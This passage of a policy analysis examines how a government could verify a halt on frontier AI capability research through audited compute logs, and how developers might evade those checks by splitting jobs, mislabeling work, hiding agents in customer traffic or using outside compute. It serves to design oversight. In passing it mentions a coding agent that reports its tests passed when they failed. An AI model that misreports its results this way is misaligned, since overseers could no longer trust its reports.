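Larsen and Dean list seven ways to defeat the system. Their diagram places five between the accelerators and the database, and two between the database and the published report. The general categories include using outside compute and classifying capability research as something else. These two particularly concern them because people can exploit both without lying outright. A research team might start using an outside service, or come to describe its project mainly in terms of safety, because either choice improves the published number. Economists call this kind of distortion Goodhart's law: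 a measure gets worse once it becomes a target. Larsen and Dean propose that each disclosure state that the company is neither using outside compute nor misclassifying capability research.

They also list deception by executives and conspiracies hidden from the company's leaders. Legal liability should help with both, because a chief executive and board who could face penalties for a false report would want their staff to check it first.

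Larsen and Dean argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. They base this estimate on an analysis of possible attacks and defenses for a proposed system, not on a trial that compared auditors' findings from a real company's records with the truth.

It is also unclear what the 6% is a percentage of. It most naturally means six percentage points of the company's total compute, because the disclosure divides up that total. A reported 19% for capability research could then be as much as 25%. If it meant 6% of the reported amount, the true figure would be at most about 20%. A government that wrote such a tolerance into a rule would have to specify which it meant, and whether the error covered only the compute in the log or hidden compute too.

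The AI Futures Project's August proposal would strengthen an audit by giving auditors extensive access inside the company, like that of privileged employees. They could talk to the people doing the work and watch how teams assign accelerators. The group suggests that interviewing potential whistleblowers and protecting them legally might even be sufficient if the government imposed harsh enough penalties. That seems less likely when AI agents do much of the research, and auditors would have to rely more on records linking agents to the jobs they start.

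A government could replace the estimate with a measurement by planting test cases. With the company's permission, a separate team would run unlogged or mislabeled jobs, and the auditors would try to find them. If they found 94 out of 100, they would probably miss between 3% and 12% of similar jobs in general. This would measure the share of jobs the auditors miss, not how much compute the company misreports. The planted jobs would need to be as well disguised as real violations, or the test would underestimate how many violations the auditors miss.

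### Deciding what to count

Much existing work on compute accounting concerns the total compute that goes into a single model, because laws often apply only to models above a threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for such rules. The first is to count everything the developer spends on a project, including discarded versions, data generation and training other models that help produce the final one.

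Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. This figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches and repeated computation. Casper and colleagues argue that this would create loopholes. This way of counting would be even less suitable for a halt on research, because many discarded branches are the experiments that the government wants to stop.

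Their other principles would allow exemptions and estimates, but only with a written justification. Developers could leave out work that solely reduces risks to society, and could ignore the compute behind models and datasets that others have released for free. Regulators might still count anything a developer had released itself within the previous six months, so that it couldn't release half of its own model and then treat that half as a free resource. Developers could estimate quantities they couldn't measure exactly, in an itemized report open to audit. Regulators would review the standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

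Casper and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds for money and compute, because each can reveal activity the other misses. A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute they required, but the invoice shows what it paid. An auditor could also check payments for signs that a halted developer had moved research outside the company. For example, if payments to a data supplier suddenly increased, the auditor would have reason to ask what the supplier was doing.

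The public figures so far are also based largely on spending. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI divides research spending into final training runs and everything else, so it can't show what share of the whole fleet served customers. It is also an outside estimate of a single year, while verifying a halt would require records that auditors could check every week or two.

Any rule with a threshold creates a reason to split jobs. MIRI's draft agreement, for example, requires approval for new training runs above 10²² FLOP. A developer could declare a run of 10²⁴ FLOP as 200 separate jobs, each half the threshold. Seferis and Fist call this practice compute structuring. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, they explore the forms it could take and derive a way to detect it from what cloud providers could realistically observe.

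A developer's internal log could make it easier to detect a training run split into smaller jobs than a cloud provider's records would. Each job after the first has to start from weights that an earlier one produced, so an auditor who can see the code and files each job uses can connect them, even if they ran under different names. A cloud provider may see only an account and some measurements of machine use, but it can still notice if several accounts share payment details or take over from each other on the same data.

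Small experiments don't necessarily leave this trail. Two hundred independent tests of training methods may share no weights, and none of them would be an attempt to disguise a larger run. If the halt exempts small jobs, the auditor also has to add up the compute each team uses and limit the total.

### Who could demand the records

Larsen and Dean suggest that companies first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish since January 2026. The law forbids materially false statements about how developers comply with their frameworks, with a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation. At a rental price of $2 an hour each, 1,000 accelerators cost $672,000 for two weeks, so a company that valued the research highly might risk the penalty. Larsen and Dean want to move the disclosure as soon as possible to a channel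 with greater liability, such as financial reports or a dedicated regulation.

Companies that sell shares to the public already face liability for misleading investors. In its amended securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic said that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. A company could report how it allocates its compute in the same kind of document. But securities law protects investors, so a regulator enforcing a halt would still need its own right to inspect the underlying logs.

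The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed in September 2026, could provide auditors sooner. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The auditors could examine compute logs if their contracts covered them, but the government couldn't use a voluntary commitment to force a company to hand over its logs.

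*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes turning some of these practices into law. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits that would prevent fully automated self-improvement. Anthropic has already begun to work with embedded evaluators. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, so he proposes slower development under supervision.

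The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Evaluators could use compute logs to check these limits, though a limit on capability growth is not an order to stop research. The draft had not become law as of early December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

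California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. That could help create a group of qualified auditors, but developers could decline to take part, and a halt would require compulsory participation.

Auditors would need supervision, especially if the companies they inspect also pay them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for credible oversight of auditors, clear liability rules and a rapid increase in the number of qualified auditors. It recommends that audits cover a company's internal use of AI as well as its products, and proposes assurance levels that specify what an audit can and can't conclude. The lowest level would be the baseline for frontier AI generally, and the next would be a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A government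 relying on an audit to verify a halt would need one designed to find deliberately hidden work, which an auditor could miss by reviewing only the records a company provides.

Before any of these arrangements is ready, a government with the legal power could order developers and cloud providers to preserve the scheduler records, bills and power readings they already keep. Auditors could then establish how much compute went to research before the halt and compare it with the first report afterward.

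## Six jobs put to every check

The checks are easier to compare when they all face the same jobs. Imagine a developer with 100,000 identical accelerators, all at sites the government knows about. The government has ordered it to stop capability research, but it may still serve customers with approved models, patch those models when someone finds a fault, and do safety research. Six jobs then turn up on its accelerators (the sizes are illustrative):

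- a training run for the successor to its current model, on 20,000 accelerators for three months
- an algorithm experiment, which tries out a new training method on 64 accelerators for a day
- a reinforcement-learning run on 5,000 accelerators, of which 4,500 generate attempts at tasks and 500 update the weights
- research agents that use an approved model to plan and code the developer's next experiments
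- a safety fine-tune, which spends a day on 64 accelerators training an approved model to be more honest
- capability research that an employee does through an ordinary customer account on the developer's public service

The order allows only the safety fine-tune, so an ideal check would flag just the other five jobs. The table shows what each check would probably reveal if the developer hid or mislabeled the forbidden work.

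| Job | Full shutdown | Current on each chip | Recorded and recomputed traffic | Bandwidth and memory limits | Chip features | Audited logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor's training run | Stops it | Training | Heavy traffic between sealed groups | Make it impractical | Unapproved program or missing reports | 20% of hours unexplained |
| Experiment on 64 accelerators | Stops it | Training, among many false alarms | Nothing, if undeclared | Depends on how much text it needs | Unapproved program or 64 missing reports | 0.005% of hours unexplained |
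| Reinforcement-learning run | Stops it | Training on 500 chips, serving on 4,500 | Mismatches once the weights change | Block frequent updates | Unapproved program on 500 chips | 5% of hours unexplained |
| Research agents | Stops them | Serving | A match, with readable requests | No effect | Approved program and model | Internal account and linked jobs |
| Safety fine-tune | Stops it, though allowed | Training | Could confirm the declared job | Keep the patched model in its rack | Training program, purpose unknown | Owner, code and data |
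| Research through the public service | Stops it | Serving | A match, with readable requests | No effect | Approved program and model | A customer account |

The successor's training run is the easiest job to catch. If the developer passed it off as customer service, at least a fifth of the developer's declared compute would be false. An auditor who recomputed 30 records, chosen at random in proportion to their compute, would have a 99.9% chance of picking at least one false record.

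### Two jobs on 64 accelerators

The algorithm experiment and the safety fine-tune are the same size, and both change a model's weights. A probe on the supply cable would probably detect training in both cases, but no one could tell from the current which job the order allows.

Both are also very small. Sixty-four accelerators and their servers draw about 83 kilowatts, at a site that draws 130 megawatts when busy. Even with everything else switched off, the site meter in the earlier example could miss about 80 accelerators. An auditor who compared randomly chosen accelerators and times with the log would need about 65,000 picks over two weeks for a 95% chance of sampling the experiment at least once.

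Bandwidth caps can't stop the chips from exchanging gradients, because 64 accelerators fit inside one rack, but they can slow the delivery of training text. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens for each weight. On the efficiency assumptions in MIRI's draft agreement, 64 accelerators could then train a model with about 7 billion weights in a day, using 140 billion tokens, or 280 gigabytes of text. That text would take 32 days to enter the rack under the tight cap of 100 kilobytes a second, but less than eight hours under the loose cap of 10 megabytes a second. The tight cap would therefore be an obstacle to experiments of this size, though the developer could get around it by testing smaller models or having a model write the text inside the rack.

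The text for the safety fine-tune might be only 100 million tokens, which would enter in about half an hour, but the patched model is a terabyte and would take 116 days to leave. The verifier would have to let it out through the fast channel used for approved models. That could be useful, because inspectors could test what the patch changed before releasing the model.

If the developer logs the experiment as a safety fine-tune, the auditor has to read the script and look at the data. Baker and colleagues don't address this problem because they limit their framework to thousands of chips running for months. The staff interviews they recommend for larger violations could still help, because staff would find it awkward to describe a trial of a faster training method as honesty training.

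### Reinforcement learning in two places

The current monitors should flag the 500 accelerators that update the weights but not the 4,500 that generate attempts, so the developer might run the updates on unmonitored compute and keep generating attempts on the declared fleet.

Recomputation makes this harder, because the attempts match the declared model only as long as the approved weights produce them. After the first update, the 4,500 accelerators need the new weights to continue, and nobody has approved those. The tight cap would also delay a full copy of the new weights by 116 days. A developer could instead train a small add-on to the weights, and one gigabyte would get through in under three hours, but the recomputed answers still wouldn't match.

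A patient developer could do better by collecting millions of attempts from the approved model, declaring them as an evaluation, and doing all the learning later on other chips. Every record would then be accurate. The model would learn less from old attempts than from fresh ones, so the run would probably be slower but still possible.

A government could also try to detect the result by measuring how good the developer's models are. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but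 notes that reinforcement learning does not affect this loss. A limit on loss would therefore apply to the successor's training run but miss this run, even if this run made the model a much better programmer. The verifier would also need to test the finished model.

### The same request from two people

Better sensors can't separate the developer's research agent from a customer's coding agent, because both can run the same approved model, possibly in the same batch. They differ in who sent the request, what it contained and what happened to the answer. A verifier needs records of all three, since each can mislead on its own. The account may belong to an employee posing as a customer. A request that looks like the developer's research may be innocent, because a customer who runs a small AI company can send exactly the same text as the developer's researcher.

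The most revealing evidence is what happened to the answer. If the code runs on the developer's accelerators an hour later, the agent was almost certainly working for the developer. The log that Larsen and Dean propose would connect an agent to the jobs it launches, but that connection is lost when a person copies the answer into a new file. An auditor could look for copying by searching the developer's own code for passages that match stored answers to customers. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a developer could evade it by having another model rewrite the code.

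A rule that restricts models instead of purposes avoids some of the difficulty. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, late November 2026) compares caps on research compute with two such rules. Under a lag, a developer may use for AI research only models that are already some months old. Under a freeze, it may not use any model above a chosen level of capability. Either rule can apply to internal use alone or to customers as well.

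The version that includes customers is much easier to verify. If no one may use the newer model, the verifier doesn't need to know who asked for an answer, only which model produced it, and recomputation establishes that well. But customers would lose access to the newer model, and research agents could keep using the older one, so research would slow but not stop. The post rates caps as about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better. Ideally, a cap would be combined with a lag or freeze, since the cap would slow research immediately and the lag or freeze would bring longer-term benefits.

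### How much research the agents do

A verifier could tolerate missing AI agents if they did only a little of the research. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the company distinguishes work AI leads, in which it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take, from work in which it collaborates with people.

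The figure is limited because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, people supervised the work, and the figure measures a share of the work rather than of the compute or the progress. Even if the true figure were half as large, the trend over those six months would still be steep.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites the evaluation group METR, which found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks for at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment, published by Anthropic in April 2026, in which nine agents worked in parallel on an open-ended AI safety problem, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings in a common forum. Using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute, the agents closed 97% of the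 performance gap in the task, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

Agents need little hardware. At the network-tap designs' rate of 2,000 tokens a second per accelerator, 50 accelerators could run 1,000 agents that each write 100 tokens a second. Accelerators rarely reach that rate, and real agents also spend time reading long files. At a tenth of that rate, the 1,000 agents would occupy 500 accelerators, or 0.5% of the fleet. A verifier that looks only at totals could easily overlook them.

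This matters even if the halt stops every training run. Lifland uses the term "software overhang" for the unused improvements that pile up when training stops but research continues. Once training resumes, they could cause a burst of progress, and in the meantime a rival could steal them.

### Research by customer account

The employee with a customer account sends requests through the public service. Every check up to the audited log correctly records them as customer traffic, but the log is misleading because it puts the compute under "serving customers".

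Larsen and Dean have a separate entry for customer traffic that feeds back into training. It covers text that the developer trains on, either directly or after paraphrasing it, but it doesn't cover advice. For example, if an employee asks the public model how to fix an unstable training method and remembers the answer, no data has entered a training run.

A developer could hide many agents in customer traffic. After the cut in Larsen and Dean's example, serving customers uses 51% of compute, or 51,000 accelerators in this fleet. Hiding 500 accelerators' worth of agents in that traffic would mean disguising about 1% of it. An auditor would do better to start with the accounts than with the requests, because a large independent customer is much harder to invent than a plausible request. The auditor could look for customers that pay nothing, share a payment card with an employee, log in from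 the developer's offices, or keep no transcripts.

This loophole is worse when developers let customers fine-tune models on the developers' own accelerators. If the order counts fine-tuning as customer service, an employee could use the public service to run the experiment as well as plan it. The government could limit the size of each customer's fine-tuning jobs or suspend customer fine-tuning during the halt. A suspension would be simpler to check, but it would hurt businesses that have nothing to do with AI research.

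### Where safety research ends

Even with complete and honest records, the auditor still has to decide which jobs count as capability research. In Supplement C of their proposal, Larsen and Dean classify jobs by their effects rather than the team's intentions, so research counts as non-capability work only if its effects on capabilities are minimal. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but think the exact wording matters little as long as nobody can use the permitted compute for work with large effects on capabilities.

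That aim is sensible, but much ordinary safety work falls close to the line. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates efforts to make a particular AI system more aligned from experiments that study alignment in general, and both kinds of work produce disputes.

A developer might patch a coding agent to stop it from reporting that its tests passed when they failed. This is direct work on one model, and customers plainly benefit. But an agent that admits its mistakes is also a better programmer, and the developer's research agents might use the same model. Under a strict reading of Larsen and Dean's rule, the patch would count as capability research because it has some positive effect on capabilities. Westover and Sheffield make an exception for narrow safety work, so they might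 allow it. An inspector could test the model before and after the patch, and approve it if the model's programming scores barely change. These tests would also catch a developer that released an improved model as a long series of small "patches".

A comparison of training methods is harder to judge. Suppose a safety team trains 50 models in different ways to see which method most improves their scores on an honesty test. If one method needs only a tenth of the usual examples, it may teach programming with fewer examples too. This kind of spillover has happened before. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide the training, and it later made chatbots much more useful as products.

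Under an effects rule, the comparison counts as capability research. The safety team could fairly object that such a halt would stop much of the work that might make it safe to lift. One compromise is to allow such studies within a small, separate budget and have auditors follow the results. If the winning method later appears in the code for the next commercial model, the developer would then have to count the study as capability research.

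Disagreements of this kind add up. In Larsen and Dean's reduced allocation, other research receives 11% of compute, which is 11,000 accelerators in this example. If a fifth of that were capability research, 2,200 accelerators would be doing forbidden work, and every job would have a log entry that looked legitimate.

Westover and Sheffield also advise treating activities that need little compute as negligible, so that auditors don't waste effort classifying them. This is reasonable for a single job, but for a fleet that could run hundreds of 64-accelerator experiments, it is safe only if small experiments contribute little to progress, which is disputed.

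### Two million accelerator-hours

Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley. Larsen and Dean's estimate of what a strengthened audit could achieve, an error of about 6%, allows a rough test of how much that is worth. If the 6% refers to the whole fleet's compute, the audit could miss this much of the 33.6 million accelerator-hours available in two weeks (336 hours):

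33.6 million × 6% ≈ 2 million accelerator-hours,

2 million ÷ 336 ≈ 6,000 accelerators running throughout.

The table shows what a developer could do with that every two weeks. It uses the MIRI drafters' efficiency assumptions and, for the last row, the earlier rental price of $2 an hour.

| Use of 2 million accelerator-hours | Amount |
|---|---|
| Day-long experiments on 64 accelerators | About 1,300 |
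| Twenty-minute tests on a model with 100 million weights | About 6 million |
| One large training run | 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.5 times DeepSeek-V3 |
| Projects like the one with nine agents | About 220 |

A developer would be unlikely to choose the large training run, because several checks would have a good chance of detecting 6,000 accelerators working together for two weeks. The experiments are a better use of hidden compute because they don't need to be linked to one another, and the developer can spread them across sites and stop any of them at short notice.

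Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. An audit with a 6% error could miss about $2.4 billion of that a year, more than five times the company's total compute spending in 2023, which was $433 million. The missed computation would exceed the 2023 amount by an even larger factor, because a dollar now buys more computation.

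### Whether small experiments are enough

People who think small experiments suffice can point to that budget. Anthropic made capable models and found better ways to train them in 2023, with far less than its current 6%. The nine-agent project also supports their view, because its $18,000 cost is trivial for a frontier developer. New ideas also tend to be tested at small scale first, since trying an untested training method on 20,000 accelerators would be reckless. If agents can propose and run thousands of cheap trials, a hidden program might find many improvements and save them for when the halt ends.

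However, the nine agents had a clear score to improve, and much research has no such score. Methods that help a small model can do nothing for a large one, or even make it worse. Developers seem to believe this, judging by their budgets. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent more than $4 billion, over 90% of its 2024 research compute budget, on things other than the final training runs of released models. It would have had little reason to spend that much if cheap experiments could answer most questions.

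Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* develops the case for scale. If compute for experiments is the bottleneck, more researchers add little, because they all wait for the same chips. An AI researcher would then not be worth running unless its ideas were better than the best human's. Only better judgment about which experiments will work gets more out of a fixed supply of chips.

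There is some evidence that agents' judgment is improving. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at difficult points in real projects, Claude matched the human's judgment about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Matching one researcher's judgment about a single step falls far short of having better ideas than the best researcher in the field.

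Estimates of how much extra labor would speed up AI progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if a developer's staff could work about five times as fast. It puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's model at around eight. It also quotes Anthropic's estimate that a doubling would need roughly ten times the boost the company had observed, or about 40-fold if that boost was fourfold. Redwood Research finds this hard to believe. If Anthropic is right, a halt could rely mostly on controlling experiment compute, but if Redwood Research is right, hidden research agents are a serious problem even when they have few chips for experiments.

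Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, offers a number that lies between the two camps. More compute lets a developer run more experiments and more AI researchers side by side, but research doesn't divide neatly into parallel pieces. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast. That is close to a square-root rule:

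research speed ≈ (research compute)^0.51.

The next table applies this rule to the imagined fleet, starting from the 64,000 accelerators that capability research would occupy in Larsen and Dean's example.

| Rule | Research accelerators if the developer complies | Research speed | With 6,000 more hidden | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 64,000 | 100% | – | – |
| Cap at 19% | 19,000 | 54% | 25,000 | 62% |
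| Ban | 0 | 0% | 6,000 | 30% |

The same 6% error is a modest problem for a cap but a serious one for a ban. Cheating raises research speed from 54% to 62% under the cap, but from zero to 30% under the ban, because the first few thousand accelerators add the most speed. An audit of this quality is probably good enough for a government that wants only to slow research, but it is not good enough for one that wants to stop it.

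The 30% is a rough guide at best, because Parrack's estimate compares two developers whose compute differs by a factor of 3.5, and the table extends it to a factor of more than ten. Secrecy would slow the work further, since hidden experiments have to stay small and scattered and researchers can't discuss them freely. Agents on customer accounts could speed it up by supplying labor that doesn't count toward the 6,000 accelerators.

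In image recognition, for example, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every nine months up to 2022. At full speed, a year of such progress cuts the compute by 60%. At 30% of that speed, a year of hidden research would still cut it by about a quarter, and the developer could use all of those savings in its first training run after the halt.
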